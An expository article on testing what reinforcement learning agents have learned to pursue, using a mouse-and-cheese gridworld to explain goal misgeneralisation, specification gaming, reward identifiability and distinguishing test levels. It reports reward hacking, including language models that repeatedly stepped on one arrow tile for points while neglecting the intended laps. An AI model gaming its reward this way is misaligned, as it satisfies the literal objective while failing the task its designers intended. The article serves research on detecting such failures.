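# Testing on novel states what a reinforcement learning agent has learned to pursue: reward hypotheses in gridworlds

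## Gridworlds, rewards and hypotheses about what an agent learned

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to act in an environment. The agent receives a number, called a reward, after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Training produces behaviour but no description of it. An agent that does well may be pursuing what its designer intended, or something else that was always in the same place during training. A reward hypothesis is a claim that the trained agent behaves as if it maximises a stated reward function. Researchers test such claims by putting the agent in situations that were absent from its training and watching where it goes. Much of this work uses gridworlds, which are very small environments made of square cells.

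### A mouse in a 5 by 5 grid

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a gridworld as a two-dimensional grid of cells, like a chess board, in which the agent occupies one cell and can move only to the four cells next to it. In a simple example, a mouse starts in the bottom-right cell of a 5 by 5 grid with no walls except the outer edge. During training, a piece of cheese always lies in the top-left cell. The mouse needs at least eight moves to reach it, four up and four left. This example simplifies one from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), in which a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner.

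A state is everything that affects what can happen next, which here means the positions of the mouse and the cheese. If the cheese could be in any cell, there would be 25 × 24 = 600 states in which the mouse has not yet reached it. Training includes only the 24 with the cheese in the top left cell, so the other 576 are novel. The actions are up, down, left and right, and a move into the outer edge leaves the mouse where it was. A level is one particular layout, with its walls, objects and starting cell. Abdel Sadek and colleagues train on many randomly drawn levels, whereas this mouse has trained on only one.

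The reward function is the rule that hands out the numbers. In the example it pays 1 for the move that reaches the cheese, which ends the episode (one run from start to finish), and 0 for every other move. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and most researchers discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a mouse that reaches the cheese on its eighth move earns 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. If it wastes two moves on the way it earns 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Discounting makes haste pay. (Leike and colleagues get the same effect in their own grids without discounting, by charging 1 point per step and paying 50 at the goal.)

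A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher return. The training level has many optimal policies because the agent can make its four moves up and four moves left in any order. This gives 70 shortest routes, each with a return of 0.48.

### Three explanations of the same eight moves

Suppose the mouse has finished training and now takes one of those 70 routes every time. At least three explanations are available.

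- The cheese hypothesis: the mouse behaves as if a reward of 1 awaits it wherever the cheese is.
- The corner hypothesis: the mouse behaves as if a reward of 1 awaits it in the top-left cell, whatever lies there.
- The habit hypothesis: the mouse steps up or left, whichever is free, and is not after anything.

The training runs don't favour any of the three hypotheses. If the mouse seeks the cheese, its best routes are the 70 shortest ones. If it seeks the corner, its best routes and their returns are the same, because the cheese is in the corner. If it has the habit, it never steps down or right, so it arrives after exactly four moves up and four moves left, which is also one of the 70 routes. More training runs would not help, because they would all take place in the same level.

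*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that two goals may produce the same behaviour during training but different behaviour out of distribution, meaning in kinds of situations that the training levels contained very rarely or never.

Unlike its two rivals, the habit hypothesis involves no goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents trained without enough variety tend to memorise simple sequences of actions, and a mouse that has known only one level has had no variety. For a policy that solves a small maze with a fixed start and a fixed goal, they list much the same possibilities: it may go to the old goal cell after the goal has moved, it may repeat a memorised path and act at random off it, or it may reach the goal from anywhere. Such habits do occur in practice. In *Learning Tree-Based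 Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), one agent trained with its goal always in the top-right corner had learned only to follow the wall and keep out of the lava.

The words "behaves as if" describe only the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count behaviour as consistent with a goal when the agent performs that task well in the setting at hand. They do not require the agent to represent the goal internally or to have anything like a desire for it, and they note that several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour. By this standard, the mouse in its training level has both the goal of reaching the cheese and the goal of reaching the corner. Asking which one it "really" has means asking what it would do in some other level.

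(The phrase "reward hypothesis" has two unrelated uses: for Richard Sutton's thesis that all goals and purposes can be expressed as the maximisation of expected cumulative reward, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines, and for candidate reward functions proposed for use in training, as in the work of Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*.)

### What "true objective" can mean

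People who discuss such agents often use "true objective" to mean different things. It can mean the reward that the training program paid out. It can also mean what the designer wanted, which Leike and colleagues write as a separate "performance function" that the agent never observes. They concede that outside a toy environment this function exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer wishes for. Finally, it can mean what the trained agent pursues, which Langosco and colleagues call the "behavioral objective".

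Published work does not always distinguish the training reward from what the designer wants. Langosco and colleagues call the training reward the "intended objective", and Abdel Sadek and colleagues call it the "true goal". These names fit because both groups assume that the designer has rewarded exactly the right thing. The assumption also holds in the cheese example, where the designer wants the mouse to reach the cheese and rewards it for doing so.

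Now suppose that the mouse seeks the corner, although nobody wanted it to. "It seeks the corner" is still the correct hypothesis about what the agent pursues. A test on novel states checks what the agent pursues, not whether the designer wanted it to. The corner hypothesis can therefore pass every such test, which would be evidence that the agent learned a goal the designer did not want.

Whether a run counts as a failure depends on what the designer intended, which observing the agent cannot reveal. In one experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The training reward was equally consistent with a designer who wanted the agent to reach lines and one who wanted it to reach yellow things. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a follow-up study that used a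 5 by 5 maze, therefore says that goal misgeneralisation occurred if the designer had meant the line. An agent that goes to the gem has behaved as intended if the designer meant yellow.

### A wrong reward, and a right reward wrongly generalised

An agent can end up doing something unwanted in two quite different ways, and in a grid they can look identical.

Suppose the designer wants the mouse to find cheese, but writes a reward function that gives reward for entering the top-left cell, because the cheese has always been there. One day the cheese is in the bottom-left corner. The mouse goes up the right-hand side and along the top, collects its full reward, and finds no cheese. The mouse did what was rewarded, so the fault lies in the reward function. This is called specification gaming, or reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour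 that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome".

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues from 2022, under which a proxy reward is hackable if some policy scores strictly higher than another under the proxy but strictly lower under the true reward. A reward for entering the top-left cell meets that definition if the cheese can be elsewhere.

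*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) places language models in text versions of the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues. In one of these, Boat Race, the designer wants the agent to complete laps of a track, but the reward function gives points for stepping onto arrow tiles. After reinforcement learning on that reward, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters stepped back and forth on a single arrow tile. They collected about 22 points of reward, but their hidden score for the intended task ended near 0, compared with roughly 50 for an agent that completes laps.

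The mouse can still learn the wrong goal if the designer corrects the reward function so that it rewards only reaching the cheese. If the designer trains the mouse with the cheese always in the top-left corner, then moves the cheese to the bottom-left corner, the mouse may well go up the right-hand side and along the top as before, but now it gets no reward. The rewards in training were all correct, but the mouse generalised from them to the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which is competent pursuit of an unintended goal in novel levels after training on a correct reward. Here, reaching the top-left corner is a proxy goal, a different reward function that calls for nearly the same behaviour in training.

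The two runs match step for step, so an observer cannot tell from the path alone which fault is present, but can tell from the reward. Langosco and colleagues note that behaviour due to a misspecified reward still scores highly on that reward, whereas an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained with. To fix specification gaming, the designer needs a better reward function. In goal misgeneralisation there is nothing in the reward function to repair, so the designer has to change the training levels or the way the agent learns.

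Both differ from a capability failure, in which the agent's behaviour in a novel level serves no goal well. A mouse that shuttles between two cells once the cheese has moved is no longer coping, and it is not useful to say that it has acquired a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation therefore requires the agent to have the capabilities that the intended goal would need in the new setting. Langosco and colleagues instead require the agent to act in a goal-directed way and earn low reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* objects that they never formally define "low". The omission hardly matters with one piece of cheese in an open grid, since the mouse either gets it or does not. It matters more in levels with many objects, where an agent can do somewhat worse than it should without doing badly.

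### Why researchers use grids

A small gridworld, such as a 25-cell grid with a mouse in it, is useful because a researcher can compute exactly what each hypothesis predicts before the agent moves. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives this reason for using the grids of Leike and colleagues, which are small enough that researchers can write down reward functions the agent never trained on and solve for the best actions under each.

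For the cheese hypothesis, the calculation starts at the cheese and works backwards. A mouse one step away can earn 1, a mouse two steps away 0.9, a mouse three steps away 0.81, and so on until every cell has a value. The best move from any cell is to a neighbour with a higher value, or onto the cheese itself. For the corner hypothesis, the researcher repeats the procedure from the top-left cell. If the cheese now moves to the top-right corner, a cheese-seeking mouse has one best route, straight up in four moves, worth 0.9³ or about 0.73. The corner-seeking mouse still has the same 70 best routes, and only one of them passes through the new cheese cell. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call levels like this one, where pursuing the proxy goal does badly on the intended goal, "distinguishing levels".

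Grids also let a researcher change one thing at a time. The cheese can move while everything else stays put, whereas moving an object in a photograph or a street scene also alters shadows, backgrounds and much else, and the agent may respond to any of these. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) train agents in mazes of 8 by 8 cells to reach an object of a given colour and shape, then offer each agent two objects and record which it reaches first. Four colours and six shapes make 24 possible objects and 276 pairs, and they run 100 episodes for each pair. When the two objects share a colour and differ in shape, a steady preference reflects shape. The agents see the maze as an image of 128 by 128 pixels rather than a list of cells, which makes the learning problem a little more like that of larger systems, while the maze itself stays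 simple enough to control.

Leike and colleagues claim that this simplicity makes the learning problem easy and limits confounding factors. They also suggest treating grids as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that misbehaves in a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells is unlikely to behave well where the stakes are real and testing is harder. But a mouse that follows the cheese into all 25 cells may still misbehave elsewhere, because very few things could have gone wrong in that test.

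## Why training behaviour fits many reward functions

The mouse's eight moves in the 5 by 5 grid fitted three explanations, but they fit far more than three reward functions. The mathematics of this problem comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a researcher infers from an agent's behaviour a reward function that the behaviour would maximise. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) calls the central difficulty "degeneracy", meaning that the observed policy is optimal for a large set of reward functions. Later work calls the reward function "partially identifiable", which means that even unlimited data would narrow it down only to a set.

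The simplest reward function that fits the training behaviour is zero everywhere. Every policy then has a return of 0, so all policies are optimal and the reward function fits any behaviour. For example, a mouse that walks into a wall all day is as optimal as one that walks straight to the cheese.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives Ng and Russell's test for whether a reward function fits a policy. If the reward depends only on the state, a policy is optimal exactly when its action in each state leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. A reward of zero everywhere passes this test because it makes all states equally valuable. Ng and Russell therefore preferred reward functions that separate the observed policy from worse ones as sharply as possible. This rules out the zero reward, but the researcher chooses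 that preference rather than deriving it from the data.

Another way to exclude indifference is to assume more about the agent. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) includes one such assumption, that the agent takes every optimal action some of the time. An indifferent mouse would then sometimes wander away from the cheese, so a mouse that never does so is not indifferent. But even under this assumption, many other reward functions still fit the mouse's behaviour.

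### Moving reward along a corridor

As an example, a mouse moves through a corridor of three cells, left, middle and right, with cheese in the right cell. Entering the right cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0. The mouse has two actions, "left" and "right", and if it chooses "left" in the left cell, it stays where it is. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a way to alter a reward function without altering the best behaviour, now known as potential shaping. The researcher picks any number Φ(s) for each state s and calls it the potential of that state. If R(s, a, s′) is the original reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, the new reward is

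R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Each move subtracts the potential of the state the agent leaves from its reward and adds the discounted potential of the state it enters. States that end the episode must have a potential of 0. Suppose the middle cell has a potential of 20 and the other two cells have a potential of 0.

| Step | Cheese reward | Added term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left cell to middle cell | 0 | 0.9 × 20 − 0 = 18 | 18 |
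| Middle cell to cheese | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20 | −19 |
| Middle cell to left cell | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20 | −20 |
| Bump in left cell | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

The best behaviour under the rewards in the last column is the same as before, although anyone who saw only that column might think that the designer wanted the mouse in the middle cell and away from the cheese. From the left cell, walking to the cheese earns 18 + 0.9 × (−19) = 0.9, the same as under the original reward. Shuttling between the left and middle cells earns 18 − 0.9 × 20 = 0 per round trip, and standing still in the left cell also earns 0. From the middle cell, taking the cheese earns −19, while going back to the left cell first and then walking to the cheese earns −19.19.

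This works because the added terms cancel. If an episode passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and the second adds γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)). The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and so do the terms for every later state. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, which is the same for every route from a given start, so the ranking of the routes does not change.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that potential shaping is the only change that is safe in every environment, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Many more changes are safe in one particular environment, and Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which. In the corridor, the rewards for the two correct steps can be any numbers, provided that the rewards for the two wrong steps are low enough. Knowing that a mouse always goes right therefore doesn't determine any of the four numbers in its reward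 function.

### Which ambiguities matter in a new level

Much of this ambiguity does no harm. Skalse and colleagues consider ambiguity harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result. A researcher who wants to predict what the mouse will do in the same corridor can therefore use any of these reward functions.

Reward functions that fit the same training behaviour can lead to different behaviour in a new level. For example, an action reward that scores 0 for choosing "right" and −1 for choosing "left" fits the corridor perfectly, since the best policy is always to choose "right". Suppose the controls are then reversed, so that "right" moves the mouse left. A mouse that plans with the cheese reward and knows about the reversal will choose "left" and reach the cheese. A mouse that plans with the action reward will keep choosing "right" and end up against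 the left-hand wall.

The shaped reward in the table still leads the mouse to the cheese after the reversal, because it depends only on which cell the mouse leaves and which it enters, whatever action it takes. Although this reward function looks absurd, it correctly predicts what the mouse does in the new level, which the tidier one fails to do.

A mouse that sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about its reward function than one that always acts optimally, because the frequency of each mistake depends on how much return it loses. Skalse and colleagues also study "Boltzmann-rational" agents, which choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(βA). Here A is the action's advantage, which is zero for the best action and minus the lost return for a worse one, and β sets how reliably the agent avoids losses. Under the cheese reward, choosing "left" loses 0.09 in the left cell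 and 0.19 in the middle cell. With β = 10, the mouse would choose "right" over "left" by about 2.5 to 1 in the left cell and 6.7 to 1 in the middle cell. Under the action reward, the loss is 1 in both cells, so the mouse would choose "left" equally often in each, and comparing its choices in the two cells would distinguish the two reward functions.

However, these mistakes do not distinguish the cheese reward from every action reward. The mouse makes exactly the same mistakes if "left" carries a penalty of 0.09 in the left cell and 0.19 in the middle cell, and "right" carries no penalty. This action reward fails when the controls are reversed, just as the simpler one did.

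Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Even a complete record of a Boltzmann-rational policy can't rule out two kinds of change to the reward function. One is potential shaping. The other, which they call S′-redistribution, is any change that keeps the expected reward of each action in each state the same. This includes arbitrary changes to the reward for steps that were impossible in the training level. In the original corridor, the mouse can never choose "left" in the middle cell and arrive at the cheese, so the reward for doing so could be anything. When the controls are reversed, "left" does lead to the cheese, and that reward affects which action is best.

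They also show that wherever an action has a different effect in the new level than in the old one, its expected reward there can take any value and still fit the old data. This is true even with access to the agent's Q-function, which gives the return it expects from each action in each state. The result holds only if the reward can depend on the state the agent arrives in.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example in a gridworld with a slippery floor. An agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function gives a reward of 1 for every step with a rightward component. Another gives −1 for a step straight to the right but enough on the diagonals that the average reward for trying to go right is also 1. No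 policy on the slippery floor can distinguish the two. On a floor that isn't slippery, the first reward function makes the agent go right and the second makes it go left.

Potential-shaping terms cancel only at the discount factor used to compute them. If the mouse plans with the shaped reward in the table but a discount factor of 0.99, walking from the left cell to the cheese earns 18 − 0.99 × 19 = −0.81, so it does better to stay put. With a discount factor of 0.8, it shuttles between the left and middle cells forever, because each round trip earns 18 − 0.8 × 20 = 2. The ambiguity is therefore harmful if the agent's discount factor changes, though not if only the level's controls do.

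### States the mouse never enters

The ambiguity described so far concerns states the mouse visited in training. More arises in states it never saw, which in the 5 by 5 grid are all the states where the cheese is outside its usual corner.

If three cells lie behind a locked door and the reward for entering each is either 0 or 1, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible reward functions. All eight fit whatever the mouse does on its side of the door. With n unseen cells and two possible values for each, 2ⁿ reward functions fit equally well. The 5 by 5 grid has 576 unseen states, which gives 2⁵⁷⁶ reward functions, a number with 174 digits.

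The count needs a correction for places that the agent could enter but doesn't. If the mouse starts in the middle cell of the corridor, it goes right and never enters the left cell. If stepping into the left cell gives a reward of r, a mouse that goes left first and then comes back for the cheese earns r + 0.81, whereas one that goes straight to the cheese earns 1. The mouse would do better to go left if r were more than 0.19. Because it never does, r must be at most 0.19, but its behaviour sets no lower limit, so a reward of −1,000 fits as well as a reward of 0.

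Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. The reward can vary greatly, though not arbitrarily, in states that an optimal agent could reach but does not visit. Such a state can even have a large reward if the step leading to it carries a penalty big enough to cancel that reward. The figure of 2ⁿ is therefore exact for states that the agent cannot reach in training, but for states within reach it holds only if none of the combinations would have made a different route better.

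Most of these reward functions assign rewards to unseen states in no pattern. Nobody would propose them, but the training behaviour does not rule them out. Skalse and colleagues note that when two environments have very different reachable states, the inferred reward function depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

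### When the planner is unknown too

So far, the reward has been unknown, but the planner, the step that turns reward into behaviour, has been known. The mouse either acted optimally or made mistakes according to a known formula. If the planner is also unknown, new combinations of planner and reward can explain the same behaviour.

A mouse that always goes right in the corridor may have a planner that picks the best action and a reward of 1 for the cheese. It may equally have a planner that picks the worst action and a reward of −1 for the cheese. Or its planner may choose "right" regardless of the reward, in which case the reward can be anything, including zero everywhere. (This last possibility is the habit hypothesis again.)

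Preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to identify the reward function, according to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018). As Skalse and Abate summarise the result, nobody can learn both the reward function and the planner from a single data set by favouring pairs that are simple when taken together. The corridor suggests why. Changing the description from a mouse that seeks cheese to one that tries to avoid cheese and perversely fails takes two minus signs, which add almost nothing to its length. The description "always choose right" is also shorter than any that mentions cheese.

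Testing on novel states can't distinguish a planner that picks the best action under a reward function from one that picks the worst action under its negative, because the two act identically in every level. This doesn't affect predictions, or a reward hypothesis that claims only that the agent acts as if it were pursuing that reward. For a trained agent, training also provides evidence, because it pushes the agent towards behaviour that earns more reward. This makes a planner that seeks the worst outcome very implausible, and much less plausible than a habit.

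Suppose the researcher assumes a sensible planner but gets it slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate measure the resulting error as a distance between reward functions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two reward functions are at distance 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and at distance 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs are close to 0.5. If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the researcher cannot guarantee an error below 0.5. The same holds if the researcher is slightly wrong about how the environment responds to actions.

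The corridor shows how such a small error can matter. If the middle cell has a potential of 1,000 instead of 20, stepping into it gives a reward of 900, and moving on to the cheese gives −999. At a discount factor of 0.9, the mouse still walks to the cheese, for a return of 0.9. At 0.901, an error of 0.001, the same walk would return 900 − 0.901 × 999, or about −0.1, so the mouse would stay in the left cell.

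Errors in the record of behaviour can be just as damaging. A Boltzmann-rational mouse that very slightly likes cheese and one that very slightly dislikes it both act almost at random, so a researcher who has watched a limited number of moves may mistake one for the other. Ruling out reward functions with tiny rewards doesn't fix this, because a reward function can combine a faint preference with large shaping terms. Skalse and Abate prove that the problem affects every planner whose behaviour changes smoothly with the reward. However, a wrong value of β, the reliability setting, doesn't change the inferred ranking of policies.

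These are worst-case results, and a single contrived pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. The corridor with a potential of 1,000 is contrived in this way. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of reward functions might avoid some of the problems, as long as the true one is still included. A researcher who compares the cheese hypothesis with the corner hypothesis has only two candidates, and neither contains huge rewards that cancel out. The results are more worrying for anyone who searches all possible reward functions for one that fits.

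### What narrows the set

Reward functions that produce the same behaviour under one discount factor or set of controls can produce different behaviour under another. Observing behaviour under the same reward in several conditions should therefore rule out some candidates. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove exactly when this is enough to identify the reward.

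Their agents, which they call experts, maximise discounted reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices varied. The bonus is the entropy of the policy multiplied by a weight λ. Every action then has some probability, and the frequencies show how strongly the expert prefers one action to another. With a single expert, the researcher can assign any value v(s) to every state and find exactly one reward function that fits:

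r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

Here π(a|s) is the observed probability of action a in state s, and E[v(s′)] is the average value of the next state. An environment with 100 states therefore leaves 100 values of v free, which is equivalent to the freedom that potential shaping allows.

A second expert with the same reward, but a different discount factor or different dynamics, gives a second formula of this kind. The two formulas must produce the same r(s, a) for every state and action, which gives a system of linear equations. The system has 2|S| unknowns, one for each expert in each of the |S| states. Adding a constant to every reward never affects behaviour in this setting, so one degree of freedom always remains. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is determined up to that constant if and only if the system's matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that the system contains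 2|S| − 1 independent equations.

If the two experts differ only in their discount factors, the condition is simple enough to check by hand in a small grid. The check is to assign each cell a value so that, from any given cell, all actions lead to the same expected value. The reward is identifiable if this is possible only when all the values are equal. In the corridor, actions from the left cell lead to the left and middle cells, so those two must have equal values. Actions from the middle cell lead to the left and right cells, so those must be equal too. All three values are the same, and the condition holds. This calculation requires the mouse to remain in the cheese cell, because the theory assumes that episodes do not end. Observing two mice with discount factors of 0.8 and 0.9 would therefore identify their common reward up to a constant.

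Rolland and colleagues checked the general condition on 100 randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions. The rank was 35 every time, which is the required 2 × 18 − 1. They also used a gridworld of 100 cells where a random move replaced the expert's chosen move with probability 0.4 for one expert and 0.2 for the other. The condition held, and the reward they recovered matched the true one up to a constant. The condition also held when the two experts had the same randomness but different discount factors.

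No number of experts is enough to identify the reward function if part of the environment, such as the wind, changes independently of the agent and everything else. The agent cannot affect how often the wind blows from the north, so a reward for every moment of north wind does not affect its behaviour. In a windy grid with 400 states, Rolland and colleagues found that each additional expert narrowed the set of compatible reward functions until they had four, after which more experts added nothing. The recovered reward was still wrong in places, but it produced an optimal policy under winds that none of the experts had faced. Rolland and colleagues also prove that rewards inferred from two environments carry over to a third exactly when observing an expert in the third would not have narrowed the set any further.

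Restricting the form of the reward can also help identify it. In an economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest, again with 400 states, the matrix for two experts had rank 552, below the required 799. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, remaining capital and investment. This assumption was enough to identify the reward exactly, including the constant.

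An even simpler restriction is to assume that the reward depends on where the agent is, not on what it does. A single expert is then enough, under the same condition that the corridor satisfied for two discount factors. But this assumption rules out the reward on "left" and "right" before any data are collected, so if the mouse had learned to prefer "right", the researcher would have excluded the correct answer.

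Skalse and colleagues observe that most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities when the environment is fixed, and suggest reducing them with data from several environments. Rolland and colleagues assume that every expert shares one reward and acts optimally in its own environment, but trained agents may not meet these assumptions. Two mice trained separately may have learned different goals. If the same mouse is put in a corridor with reversed controls, it may go the wrong way because it never learned to use them, and its behaviour would then reveal little about its goal. Moving the cheese is less demanding because the mouse's actions still work as they did in training.

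## Why novel states can tell an objective from a coincidence

Moving the cheese is one example of a general method. When several explanations fit an agent's training behaviour, a researcher can put the agent in a level where the explanations predict different behaviour and see which prediction is correct. The argument for this method has five steps.

1. Several hypotheses fit the training behaviour equally well.
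2. Equal fit gives no evidence for one over another.
3. In some novel levels, the hypotheses predict different behaviour.
4. The agent is still competent in those levels.
5. The hypothesis that predicts what the agent does there therefore describes it better than the others do.

The mouse's eight moves in the 5 by 5 grid illustrate the first step because they fit the cheese, corner and habit hypotheses alike. The other four steps are open to objections that affect how a researcher should design a test.

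### What a level is worth in odds

By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after an observation are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

Suppose a researcher starts with odds of 1 to 1 on whether the mouse is pursuing the cheese or the corner. The mouse is a little unreliable, so under either hypothesis it has a 0.9 probability of reaching its own target and a 0.1 probability of reaching the other one. In training the two targets are the same cell, so the mouse is equally likely to arrive there under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio for each level is therefore 1, and after a thousand training levels the odds are still 1 to 1.

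Now the researcher moves the cheese, and the mouse goes to it. The ratio is 0.9/0.1, so this level makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of the cheese. Three such levels make them 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1. If the mouse goes once to the cheese and once to the corner, the odds return to 1 to 1.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the mouse's errors in different levels are independent. If a mouse with a fixed policy runs the same level three times, it produces the same result each time, and the odds stay at 9 to 1. Moving the cheese by a single cell between the three levels adds little more evidence.

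Machine-learning researchers usually check a trained system on held-out data, meaning examples from the training distribution that were not used in training. Held-out levels can expose a mouse that has memorised a path through particular walls. They cannot show whether the mouse is pursuing the cheese or the corner, because the cheese is in the corner in these levels too, and both hypotheses predict success in all of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues evaluated their agents on 256 levels in which the goal and its proxy coincided. In both of their cheese environments, every training set-up produced agents that scored well, including those whose agents missed the cheese when it was elsewhere.

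If the training distribution contains a few levels with the cheese elsewhere, held-out levels can contain them too, but this hardly helps. If one level in 10,000 is like this, a thousand held-out levels have only about a 10% chance of including any. If one is included and the mouse fails it, the mouse's success rate falls from 100% to 99.9%, which most people would attribute to noise.

A researcher may have good reason to favour one hypothesis before any test, and the calculation allows for this. If two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, the odds between them stay where they started, which need not be 1 to 1. Brown and Young found that shape tended to influence their agents' choices more than colour did, and that goals from an early stage of training persisted after a later stage. Someone who knew this could reasonably start with uneven odds for a new agent of the same kind. Measurements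 of the agent's internal workings could also shift the odds. But even if a researcher starts at 20 to 1 for the corner, the odds should be 729 to 20, or about 36 to 1, for the cheese after the mouse has gone to it in three separate levels.

### Levels that distinguish two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a formal definition of the levels that matter. Let V(π, θ, R) be the expected return of policy π in level θ under reward function R, and let Opt(R, θ) be the set of policies for which this return is as high as possible. R is the true goal and R̃ is the proxy goal. A level θ is *non-distinguishing* if

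Opt(R̃, θ) ⊆ Opt(R, θ).

Every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. The mouse's training level meets this condition, because every shortest route to the corner is a shortest route to the cheese.

The definition of a distinguishing level includes a constant C ≥ 0, which sets how large a loss has to be before it counts. Let Opt(R, θ, C) be the set of policies whose return under R is within C of the best:

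Opt(R, θ, C) = {π : V(π, θ, R) ≥ max V(π′, θ, R) − C},

where the maximum is over all policies π′. A level is *possibly C-distinguishing* if

Opt(R̃, θ) ⊈ Opt(R, θ, C).

A level is possibly C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a return more than C below the best possible under the true goal. With the cheese in the top-right corner of the 5 by 5 grid, the best return under the cheese reward is about 0.73, while a mouse that goes left along the bottom and then up to the top-left corner earns 0. The level is therefore possibly C-distinguishing for any C below 0.73.

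When C is 0, every level falls into exactly one of the two classes. When C is larger, some levels fall into neither. If C is 0.8, for example, the top-right level is not distinguishing, because a mouse can win at most 0.73 there and so cannot lose 0.8. It is not non-distinguishing either, because the corner-seeking mouse still does worse than it could.

The word "possibly" covers cases such as a level where walls cut off the top-left corner but not the cheese. Every policy then earns 0 under the corner reward, so every policy is optimal for it, including some that avoid the cheese. The level therefore counts as distinguishing, but a mouse that pursues the corner might still pick up the cheese, so a researcher who sees it do so learns little.

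The two goals play different roles in the definitions because Abdel Sadek and colleagues want to know whether *training* in a level would discourage the proxy goal. They also prove theorems about how common such levels must be in training. A tester wants to know which goal the mouse has already learned. Suppose walls block the mouse from reaching cheese in the bottom-left corner. All policies earn 0 under the cheese reward, so the level is non-distinguishing, and training there could not teach the mouse to prefer cheese. But if the mouse runs straight to the top-left corner, that is evidence for the corner hypothesis, since a mouse that wanted only cheese would have no reason to go there. The same level becomes distinguishing if the tester swaps the roles of the two goals.

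### Two tests for the 5 by 5 grid

The simplest test is to move the cheese, but some cells are much better than others because a mouse that pursues the corner may run into the cheese by accident. If the mouse ignores the cheese and picks one of its 70 shortest routes at random, it has a 36 in 70 chance of hitting cheese in the centre of the grid, because there are six ways to reach the centre and six ways to continue to the corner. The chance is only 1 in 70 if the cheese is in the top-right corner.

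This accident rate replaces the 0.1 in the odds calculation. If the mouse reaches the cheese in the centre, the odds in favour of the cheese hypothesis rise by a factor of only 0.9/0.51, or about 1.75. Both levels are distinguishing under the formal definition, with the same loss of 0.73, but the level with the cheese in the centre is a much weaker test.

Langosco and colleagues made a similar correction in CoinRun, a platform video game in which an agent runs and jumps towards a coin. They always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level in training, but put it in random places in the test. They calculated how often an agent would collect an invisible coin, and compared their agents with that baseline.

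Moving the cheese or the mouse does not separate the corner hypothesis from the habit of stepping up or left, because on an open grid, stepping up or left until neither is possible always leads to the top-left corner. To separate them, the researcher needs a wall that forces the mouse to step right or down to reach the corner. In the level below, M is the mouse, C is the cheese and # is a wall.

```
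C . . . .
. . . # .
# # # . .
. . . . #
. . . . M
```

The only shortest route takes ten moves: one left, two up, one right, two up and four left. A mouse that wants the corner or the cheese should take it. A mouse with the habit never steps right, so it gets stuck either in the pocket beside the walls in the third row or at the left-hand edge of the fourth row.

| Level | Cheese hypothesis | Corner hypothesis | Habit hypothesis |
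|---|---|---|---|
| Training level | Top-left corner in 8 moves | Top-left corner in 8 moves | Top-left corner in 8 moves |
| Cheese in top-right corner | Straight up in 4 moves | Top-left corner in 8 moves | Top-left corner in 8 moves |
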